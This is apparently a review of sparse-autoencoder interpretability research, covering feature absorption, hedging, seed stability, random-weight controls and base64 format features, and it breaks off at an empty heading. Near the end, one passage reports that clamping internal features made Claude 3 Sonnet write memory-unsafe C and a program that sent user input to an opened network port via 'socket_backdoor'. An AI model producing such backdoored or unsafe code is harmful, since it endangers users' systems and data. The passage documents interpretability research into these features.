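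In one of the smaller dictionaries, feature 6510 looks like a feature for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of 1. But it is inactive on the word "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. However, it is active about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

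Ablation confirmed that the model was using this contribution. Removing feature 1085, the feature for "short", reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than removing any other feature did. Removing only the part of its direction that did not lie along the probe had no significant effect, which indicates that this feature had taken over representing the fact that the word starts with S.

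The same thing happened in a toy model with four perpendicular features. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. The researchers then made one feature, the child, occur only alongside another, the parent. The SAE's parent feature became inactive whenever the child was present, and its child feature pointed along the sum of the two directions, like the merged feature in the table.

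Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their measure is conservative because it counts a word only if the probe gets it right, all the main features for the letter are inactive, and ablating one other feature has a clearly larger effect than ablating any of the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts the highest average rates in a broad set of dictionaries at about 0.35.

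"A is for Absorption" distinguishes absorption from harmless splitting. One Gemma dictionary has separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, which is harmless because anyone can find both and use them together. In absorption, a feature for words starting with S does not fire on "short", an exception nobody would guess.

The gaps in A/1/2357 resemble both absorption and the split between capital and small letters. As in absorption, the feature is inactive on some base64 tokens where another feature is active and makes nearly the same predictions, and the gap appears only in the larger dictionary. But the exceptions form a regular class, single digits, which makes this look more like the letter split. The Arabic feature, with its gap at the prefix ال ("al-"), is closer to the example of "short".

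It is also harder to say what has been absorbed, because it is disputed whether the one-layer model has a single category for base64. Gemma, by contrast, can name a word's first letter, so it clearly represents "starts with S". A probe for base64 would probably show that A/1/2364 shares part of its direction with A/1/2357, but Bricken and colleagues' conjecture predicts that too. Under either explanation, a token may still be base64 when A/1/2357 is inactive.

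### Hedging

Small dictionaries have a different fault, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE without room for two related features tends to mix some of the second into the first. The reconstruction error causes this, not the sparsity penalty.

In their simplest case, the SAE has one feature and the data has two true features. The second true feature occurs only alongside the first, in 20% of cases. The direction the SAE learned contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, whereas an ideal SAE would learn only the first.

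A short calculation that ignores the sparsity penalty and the bias gives the same result. If the SAE learns the first feature's direction exactly, it perfectly reconstructs the 80% of these inputs that contain only that feature and has a squared error of 1 on the rest, which contain both, for an average of 0.20. Tilting the direction to include 0.24 of the second feature for each unit of the first adds a small error on inputs with only the first feature but reduces the error on inputs with both by more, so the average falls to 0.15. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted feature is active no more often than before. When the two features are negatively correlated, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of the second instead.

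A/0 has only 512 features for everything in the training text, so A/0/45 may well be hedged. Its direction could lean towards digits or encoded text, which often accompany base64, and away from ordinary words. It would then activate slightly on some digits outside base64. Hedging could therefore produce the tilted directions that Bricken and colleagues suggested as a cause of weak, unrelated activations. A broad feature from a small dictionary may miss fewer relevant tokens than the features it splits into, but also activate on more unrelated ones.

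To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and trained it further. They gave an unextended copy the same extra training. If an old feature had been partly representing a missing one, its direction should shift once a new feature represented the missing one. The old features' directions shifted along the new features' directions more than along random directions. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. These sizes do not apply directly to the one-layer model, which has far less to represent.

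### Features with more than one dimension

Some properties don't fit the description used so far, in which each true feature is a single direction that is more or less active. Days of the week form a cycle, and language models appear to arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility of such features in 2023 and suggested that they might explain why splitting continues.

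*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that a standard SAE must split a multidimensional feature if it uses fewer directions at a time than the feature has dimensions. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct each point on a circle of radius 1 using one feature at a time, with an error of at most 0.1. Each feature's direction then covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so the full circle needs 32 features. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of features needed for a circle and roughly quadruples it for a sphere. In general, the minimum number grows at least in proportion to (t/ε)^(d−1), where t is the radius, ε the permitted error and d the number of dimensions.

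An SAE could avoid this by using two perpendicular features together, since any point on a circle is a combination of two coordinates. But the sparsity penalty for a point halfway between the two directions is 1.41 with both features and only 1 with a single feature aimed straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, when the penalty is weak enough and the dictionary has a spare feature, the SAE can always improve on the two-feature solution by turning the spare feature towards a point in between.

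This explanation doesn't fit the split between A/1/2357 and A/1/2364, because letters and digits are distinct categories. It could apply to finer base64 features in A/2 if the model tracked something cyclical, such as the position within each group of four characters. Each feature would then cover part of the cycle and overlap with its neighbours, and a larger dictionary would divide the cycle into smaller parts.

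Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is to let each feature be a small group of directions and to limit the number of active groups. In a comparison on GPT-2 with the same training data, their method had an average absorption of 0.046, compared with 0.114 for the best standard design. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 98.9% of the variation in the activations rather than 99.3%.

### Is there one correct set of features?

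Leask and colleagues ask whether SAEs can find "canonical" units, a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Their stitching experiments had shown that small dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether the features of large dictionaries can be divided further, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first.

The original dictionary for GPT-2 Small had 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them to rebuild the direction of each original feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the parts and had it pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time,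 while guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The parts also resembled features in an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of those in small ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique, complete list of indivisible units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so much of what distinguishes the features is still unexplained. A direction can also divide neatly into parts without being an artificial combination of them. The model may need a unit for Einstein for the same reason it may need one for "the" in physics. A meta-SAE applied to the one-layer model could show whether A/1/2364 breaks down into base64 and digits, but finding out whether the model treats them separately would require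 the tests of its predictions.

Peng and colleagues give the strongest recent argument on the other side. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of sparse features, and prove that larger dictionaries should then recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. This holds only if the SAE is allowed to use a suitable number of features at once. The theory explains why so many features in their small dictionaries persisted in all the larger ones. It also predicts that parent features lost to splitting should eventually return as dictionaries grow.

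They found examples of this in SAEs for one of their embedding models. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active on at least 88% of inputs beginning with each of ab, ah, ap and as. Its closest counterpart in a dictionary of 2,048 features was still active on all the ah inputs, but on only 24% of those with ab, 34% with ap and 39% with as. New features covered most of the inputs it missed. In much larger dictionaries, a general feature for the letter a became easy to find again.

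The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use 128 features at once, as the largest did, instead of 32 or 64. Much of the splitting may therefore come from allowing too few features at once, rather than from dictionary size.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't keep both parent and child, because the two results concern different penalties. Peng and colleagues' SAEs keep a fixed number of the most active features and don't penalize the size of their activations. Merging base64 and digit then frees one place, which matters little if there are places to spare. Under the L1 penalty that Bricken and colleagues used, merging always lowers the penalty by 0.59λ on each token where both are active. A general base64 feature might therefore reappear in a large dictionary like Peng and colleagues' but never in A/5.

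### Matryoshka SAEs

Another way to keep broad features is to train small and large dictionaries together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) does this by nesting each smaller dictionary inside the next larger one. The paper's SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features. It reconstructs the activations five times, using only the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them, and training minimises the sum of the five errors.

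If a general base64 feature is among the first 2,048 features and a feature for digits in base64 comes later, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the digits without the later feature. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active on the whole string, including the digits.

Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of active features. The results below are for an average of 40 active features per token.

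| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variation in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, but they isolated single concepts better. Most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs' scores often got worse.

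In a smaller experiment with a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one that was active on words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had a feature for "Lily", but its general feature was still active on that word.

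The inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they are small, a drawback that the absorption scores don't measure. *Feature Hedging* found that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging, and that adjusting the weight of each level improves the balance without removing either problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design doesn't ensure that the same useful features appear in every training run or at every level of sparsity.

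Finding a broad base64 feature in a Matryoshka SAE would also be weak evidence in the dispute about base64. The SAE's training rewards broad features, so the finding would show that such a feature helps to reconstruct the activations, but not that the model uses it as a unit.

### Choosing a size

A broad feature that misses few tokens is the most useful for detecting base64, so a small dictionary or the inner part of a Matryoshka SAE is a sensible place to start. In a larger dictionary, it is safer to count a token as base64 if any of the base64 features is active. Probes beat every dictionary tested on the first-letter task, which suggests also training one for comparison if labelled examples are available.

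Larger dictionaries are better for finding distinctions that nobody has thought of. A search limited to A/0 would have missed the feature for encoded text. Bricken and colleagues recommend starting with a small dictionary to see the main categories, then using a larger one to examine those of interest. But a larger dictionary also has more room for artificial combinations.

For measuring how much the model relies on base64, the choice of size matters less than ablating the whole family together.

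Dictionary size should also be varied separately from sparsity, which is how few features are active at once. In the Gemma dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested, those with few active features tended to have precise first-letter features that missed many cases, while those with many tended to have less precise features that missed fewer. The best balance between precision and coverage was at about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. These figures are for first letters in one model, so a base64 feature needs its own comparison. Training at least three sizes at two or more levels of sparsity would show whether a split depends on dictionary size or on sparsity.

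A single dictionary is not enough to support claims about the model itself. A base64 feature is a much better candidate for something the model uses if it persists across dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and if its effect on predictions isn't just the sum of simpler features' effects. It should also outperform features from random baselines.

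## Telling model structure from artifacts of the data or the method

A feature can match base64 closely for reasons that have little to do with what the language model has learned. Researchers call such a feature an artifact, but they use the word for three different problems, and a test for one may be irrelevant to the other two.

A tokenizer artifact exists only because of how the tokenizer splits text. Bricken and colleagues use "artifact" in this sense for the digit feature A/1/2364, which depends on the tokenizer merging adjacent digits. The model did learn this pattern and predicts better because of it, so the feature is a fact about the model. It is misleading only when taken as a fact about base64. Looking for the same feature in a model whose tokenizer treats digits differently would test whether it is a tokenizer artifact.

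A data artifact comes from patterns in the text, which can show up in a network's activations even if the network has learned nothing. One test is to train an SAE on a network with random weights and see whether a similar feature appears. Another is to measure whether the feature changes the trained model's predictions in a sensible way.

SAE artifacts, such as feature absorption, come from the method, for instance from the SAE's random starting point or its sparsity penalty. Researchers test for them by training a new SAE on the same activations, fixing part of an SAE at random values, or using artificial data whose true features they know.

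### Agreement between two models

Comparing models A and B, which have different random starting points, is a first check on whether the features are accidents of one training run. For each feature in A/1, Bricken and colleagues looked for the B/1 feature whose activations had the highest correlation with it over about 41 million tokens.

| Format | Feature in A/1 | Closest feature in B/1 | Correlation |
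|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
| DNA | A/1/2937 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |

The median over all features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search among neurons. The features had some advantage because B/1 has eight times as many features as model B has neurons. The team suggests that some features had no good match because the two SAEs split a broad feature differently or because the models learned different features.

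The two SAEs also learned from activations on different tokens, so the matches don't depend on one sample of text. But the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and training data, and Bricken and colleagues call matches between such similar models the most minimal kind of universality one could hope for. An artifact of the data would appear in both models, and so would any artifact that SAEs produce every time.

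Agreement across random seeds can be hard to interpret. In Neel Nanda's replication, more than half of the features were very rare, active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction. The direction reappeared with new random seeds. Nanda couldn't interpret it, but he took its recurrence as a sign that it was a real property of the model. Bricken and colleagues found a similar cluster of very rare features in their dictionaries and concluded that it was probably an artifact of SAE training.

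Finding a feature with another method is better evidence that it is not an SAE artifact. Researchers found neurons for base64, hexadecimal and capitals in the earlier SoLU models without using an SAE. The French feature A/0/14 resembles the French neuron in Pythia, a different family of models. Bricken and colleagues found the base64 feature so reliably that they used its presence to check that a new SAE was working.

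### A model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the pattern comes from the text by shuffling the entries within each of model A's weight matrices and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the same weight values but destroys their learned arrangement.

Many of the resulting features activated on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX (a typesetting language) or code, and the team found no sensible interpretation for them. The team concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the text alone provides.

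The automatic scores were less clear. Claude used its explanation of each feature to predict where the feature would be active. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than A/1's on this test, because single-token features are easy to explain. With those excluded, the A/1 features scored higher, and the shuffled model's features scored about as well as ordinary neurons. When Claude judged next tokens instead, it did no better than chance for the shuffled model.

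The result for LaTeX and code is relevant because both are formats, like base64. Random weights evidently preserve enough information for some features to respond to parts of a format. A/1/2357 should therefore be compared with the best base64 feature in the shuffled model, but the published summary doesn't include that feature's performance.

### Random weights in larger models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, except that one kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens).

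In a stricter control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so even repeats of the same word had different vectors.

For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features, then judged whether the tokens marked in passages fitted each explanation. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

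The noise control suggests that the high scores come from the consistent vector that even a random network gives each token. That consistency seems to be enough for an SAE to find features that are easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues give a short argument that random layers don't destroy this structure. Suppose a vector x is the sum of a few features out of many, so that x = Dz plus some noise, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus noise, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. In simulations, random networks with a ReLU layer also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers leave open which of these effects matters more in real transformers.

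They cite the one-layer study as a case where automatic scores did separate trained from random models. The scores did so in the test on next tokens, but in the test on activations the shuffled model had the higher median score.

Trained models have an advantage that the averages don't show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its explanation tended to be. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had good explanations. A base64 feature that responds to the tokens zf, mF and Gp should be one of these.

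A fluent explanation of a feature can mislead. The language model used to write explanations described one feature from a random model as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but the feature's top examples were Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The feature was responding to the token "Stark".

Heap and colleagues report average scores and sampled only 100 features from each SAE, so they could easily have missed a rare format feature in either the trained or the randomized models. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

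### Training the SAE again

An SAE's random starting point also affects which features it finds in a single model. The early paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found training runs robust to a change of seed, and Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size largely agreed with each other. Later studies found much less agreement between seeds.

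Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired features across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

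Some of the unshared features had good explanations, so an interpretable feature in one SAE can be missing from another. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

The type of SAE explains much of the disagreement between studies. The main comparisons used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs that used ReLU and an L1 penalty, the design used for A/1. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew.

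In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting point, and counted how often each feature reappeared with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

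| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Stable | Unstable | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |

This is weak evidence that the features in A/1 are stable too, though the model and layer differ. But a stable feature can still be an SAE artifact, because the L1 penalty favors merged features in every run and could produce the same wrong feature each time.

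Removing stable features also harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Explanations of unstable features tended to describe spelling, capitals and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of those for stable features. A description of base64 tokens would be similar, so base64 features may be unstable too.

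Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable features lie mostly in a smaller region of the activation space, and that this region is similar from one SAE to the next, so these features are not just noise. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had directions of their own and 20 shared a single plane. The 80 features reappeared almost every time. The SAEs also found the plane, but the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

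Base64 features could behave the same way. The three in A/1 have similar directions, so a new SAE might divide base64 differently while covering the same region. Comparing whole families as well as single features would test this, by measuring how much of each direction in one family the other family can reconstruct. Three random directions among 512 neurons would reconstruct only about 0.6% of a direction's squared length, so even a moderate overlap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

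Stability also partly addresses the problem raised by Heap and colleagues. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable, although automatic interpretability scores could still be high. Retraining the SAE may therefore also expose some data artifacts, but this evidence comes from one model and one type of SAE.

### Memorising common tokens

A feature may also do little more than record a frequent token sequence. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a published set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs.

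The researchers' explanation is that some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others, so an SAE can reduce its average error most by reconstructing the frequent ones accurately. In line with this, the SAEs reconstructed frequent tokens more accurately and with fewer active features. When the researchers fed GPT-2 single tokens with no other text, 76% of the features in one layer were active on at least one token.

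Dooms and Wilhelm also found that the last three tokens were usually enough to approximate the model's activations. The activations themselves therefore mostly reflect recent tokens, so single-token features need not be purely artifacts of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues instead attribute these features to small dictionaries, which merge a token's different contexts into one feature.

Random base64 offers little to memorise beyond single tokens, but real files contain repeated pieces, such as the iVBORw0KGgo that begins every PNG image in base64. Of the three base64 features, the one for encoded text, A/1/1544, is the most likely to reflect this repetition, because it responds strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which encodes six spaces. If that token activates the feature on its own, the feature may represent one common token more than encoded text.

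Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to store a separate vector for each token and add it to the reconstruction:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d + W_lookup(t)

Here t is the current token. The stored vector supplies what the token usually contributes, so the features can specialise in what the context adds. SAEs with this table reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active features, and single tokens activated fewer than 5% of their features. In a blind comparison of 20 features per SAE, the average complexity of TopK features rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 5. The sample is small, but the method is well suited to encoding-context features, because a base64 feature that the SAE still learns with the table is much less likely to be responding only to a list of odd-looking tokens.

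### SAEs with random parts

A more general problem is that a partly random SAE can score almost as well as a trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested three such baselines, mainly on Gemma 2 2B.

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, but training still adjusts the encoder, which determines when each feature is active.
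- The frozen encoder has random weights for detecting features, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability and trained SAEs scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a property of a text, such as its language or programming language. Causal editing swaps feature values between two inputs to change one of the model's predictions but not another. For example, the swap should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it predicts people there speak.

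These figures come from different baselines, and none of the three did well on everything. The table covers one layer of Gemma and one type of SAE, BatchTopK.

| | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Trained SAEs usually outperform the baselines, but often by a small margin. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, they explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

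The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can produce a similarity about 30 times larger than chance. The frozen decoder's results are harder to dismiss, although its random directions in the table follow the overall spread of the model's activations.

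All three baselines use activations from a trained language model, so they test whether the SAE has found special directions, not whether the language model has learned the category. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

The probing result is the most relevant one for formats. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, with tens of thousands of features, some will match a category by chance. A search of a large dictionary for the best base64 feature will probably find a fairly good one even if the SAE has learned nothing useful about base64. That feature therefore needs to score higher than the best feature in an equally large random baseline.

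### Recovering known features

With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether SAEs find the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated vectors that each combined about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none.

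TopK's success shows that the task was possible, but its advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its random baselines again performed almost as well. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike features in language. TopK still recovered features best on another artificial benchmark with more realistic correlations.

Korznikov and colleagues did not include ReLU with an L1 penalty in this test, so the 7% to 9% doesn't apply directly to A/1. A rough calculation suggests that format features are easier to find than the artificial ones. If the SAEs had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the three weaker types would have missed everything active on less than about 3% of inputs, and TopK would have missed everything below about 0.09%. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, yet A/1 has a clear feature for it. Long runs of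 distinctive tokens probably make such features easier to find. But nobody knows the true direction for Arabic script in model A, if there is one, so even a clear feature's direction could be somewhat wrong.

### Why specificity is weak evidence for formats

Base64 is easy to tell from English, even from the activations of an untrained network. For example, a network could give every token in its vocabulary a random vector and average the vectors of the last 20 tokens. The average would include the vectors for tokens such as "zf" and "Gp" inside a base64 string, and those for "the" and "of" in English text. Adding up the vectors for typical base64 tokens gives a direction that separates the two kinds of text well.

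High specificity for base64 is therefore weaker evidence of learning than high specificity for sarcasm, because the same words occur in sarcastic and sincere text. Stronger evidence for a format feature comes from cases where token counts can't identify the format, such as "fr" in a base64 string and "fr" in a list of languages. Even then, an average over recent tokens would often be enough to tell them apart.

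A feature's effects on predictions are stronger evidence of model structure, because random weights don't produce sensible effects. In the shuffled model, logit weights were no better than chance, whereas in model A the base64 and DNA features favour the right tokens. Training must have created the connection between detecting these formats and predicting them.

This makes a pure data artifact unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the SAE has found the right unit. If the model represents base64 with, say, 20 narrow features, any direction that points roughly towards their average will be active on base64 and raise the probability of base64 tokens. Similarly, in the causal editing results, partly random SAEs could also change the model's output in a controlled way when an edit combined many features.

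Researchers can compare the SAE feature with a simpler direction, the model's average activation on base64 minus its average on ordinary text. They can ablate the feature and this direction separately, with changes of equal size, and measure the harm to predictions on base64 and on other text. If the SAE feature is no more precise than the simpler direction, the model does use information about base64, but the SAE has added little beyond the difference in averages.

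### A checklist

The steps below are roughly in order of increasing effort, and each supports a stronger claim than the one before. Someone who only needs a base64 detector can stop after the first, provided the feature also performs well on labelled text.

1. To claim that a feature responds to context, feed the model typical tokens of the format by themselves, then in the format and in other text. A feature that is active on zf alone may just be a list of tokens.
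2. To claim that it concerns the format and not the tokenizer, check which tokens can follow those that activate it. If the feature's effect depends on a merging rule, as with single digits, look for it in a model with a different tokenizer.
3. To claim that the model uses the information, ablate the feature on new text. Compare the harm with that from a random direction and from the difference between average activations, keeping the size of the change equal.
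4. To claim that training created the feature, train the same kind of SAE on a model with shuffled weights and search just as hard for its best base64 feature. Shuffling is a fairer control than the untrained model, because it keeps the scale of the trained weights. Running it both with and without the trained embeddings shows how much they contribute.
5. To claim that the feature is not an accident of one SAE, train several more on the same activations with different seeds. Compare directions and activations, for single features and for the whole base64 family.
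6. To claim that the SAE found a better direction than chance would, train the three baselines with frozen parts on the same data, with the same settings. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using several seeds and judging each measure separately instead of looking for one overall pass or fail.
7. To claim that language models in general have such a feature, look for it in a model with a different starting point, and then in models with different training text, tokenizers and architectures.

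## Encoding features in large models and across long passages

Most of the evidence so far comes from a model with a single MLP layer. A large model has dozens of layers, and a base64 feature could appear in any of them.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds, at the middle of the model. The residual stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They also suspect that large models often spread one feature over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on one MLP layer would capture only part of such a feature. The residual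 stream includes the contributions of all earlier layers, but not those of later ones.

The three dictionaries have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The label 1M/1013764 means feature 1013764 of the smallest dictionary. Fewer than 300 features are active on a typical token. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so about 12 million of the largest dictionary's features were active at least once.

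Even the largest of these dictionaries is incomplete. Sonnet can list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in that dictionary. For single-word concepts such as cities and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one over the number of working features. If the same rule holds for formats, all three dictionaries are easily large enough to have a feature for base64, and the larger ones could also have features for rare varieties of it.

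Logit weights don't capture effects that pass through later layers, so Templeton and colleagues also used ablation and attribution. Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every feature and token. Attribution estimates the same effect for all features at once. It multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the output would change if the residual stream moved slightly in the feature's direction. In the team's case studies, the two measures had a correlation of 0.8.

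A feature's activation predicts its effect on the model's output much less reliably than its attribution does. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Of the ten features with the largest ablation effects, eight were in the top ten by attribution, but only three were in the top ten by activation. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five most important but only the 70th most active. The most active feature on a base64 string may therefore have little effect on what the model predicts next.

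### Code features in Sonnet

The code features that the team examined most closely respond to what code does or to what is wrong with it. Feature 1M/1013764 is active on errors in code, such as the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python and similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs. The team tested these cases by writing short examples, because counting characters can't identify errors in code. They don't claim that the feature covers all errors, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

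They tested the feature's effects by clamping it, which is like pinning but also allows negative values. With a large positive value, Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no bug. With a large negative value, it predicted the output that buggy code would have given without the bug. When the prompt also ended with ">>>", which marks a new line of Python input, Sonnet rewrote the code correctly. The rewrite depended on the details of the prompt.

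Another feature, 1M/697189, is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It responds to "bar" if the code defines bar as addition but not if it defines bar as multiplication. If bar only calls a second function, foo, the feature is active when foo adds. The name "bar" is the same token in every case, so the feature must depend on the earlier code. Clamping the feature on during unrelated code made Sonnet answer as if the code performed addition.

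Two features concern security. Clamping the unsafe code feature, 1M/570621, to five times its highest observed value made Sonnet write C code that reserved one byte too few for a string and never freed the memory. The backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, made Sonnet write a program that opened a network port, sent the user's input there and used a variable called `socket_backdoor`. Both features also respond to images, such as those of hidden cameras or people getting past security measures, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

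Like the pinning results, these show what the features can cause, but not how much Sonnet ordinarily relies on them. There is better evidence of ordinary reliance for the addition feature, which was among the ten features with the strongest attributions when Sonnet had to work out the result of code containing an addition function.

Each of these four features is active only on certain parts or kinds of code, so none is an encoding-context feature. Sonnet also has features for basic syntax, which together look like the coloured highlighting in a code editor. The syntax features chosen for Python carry over to some extent to Java but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. The error feature was the only one the team had found that was clearly active across many programming languages.

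Feature splitting, which turned one base64 feature into three in the one-layer model, also occurs in Sonnet. For example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also have earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so some of their features are new rather than finer versions of old ones.

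The team also compared some features with directions found by a simpler method, subtracting the model's activity on counterexamples of a concept from its activity on examples. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But they computed each direction from only the few examples they had used to find the corresponding feature. The simpler method should do better for base64, because it is easy to generate thousands of base64 strings.

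### Format features in open models

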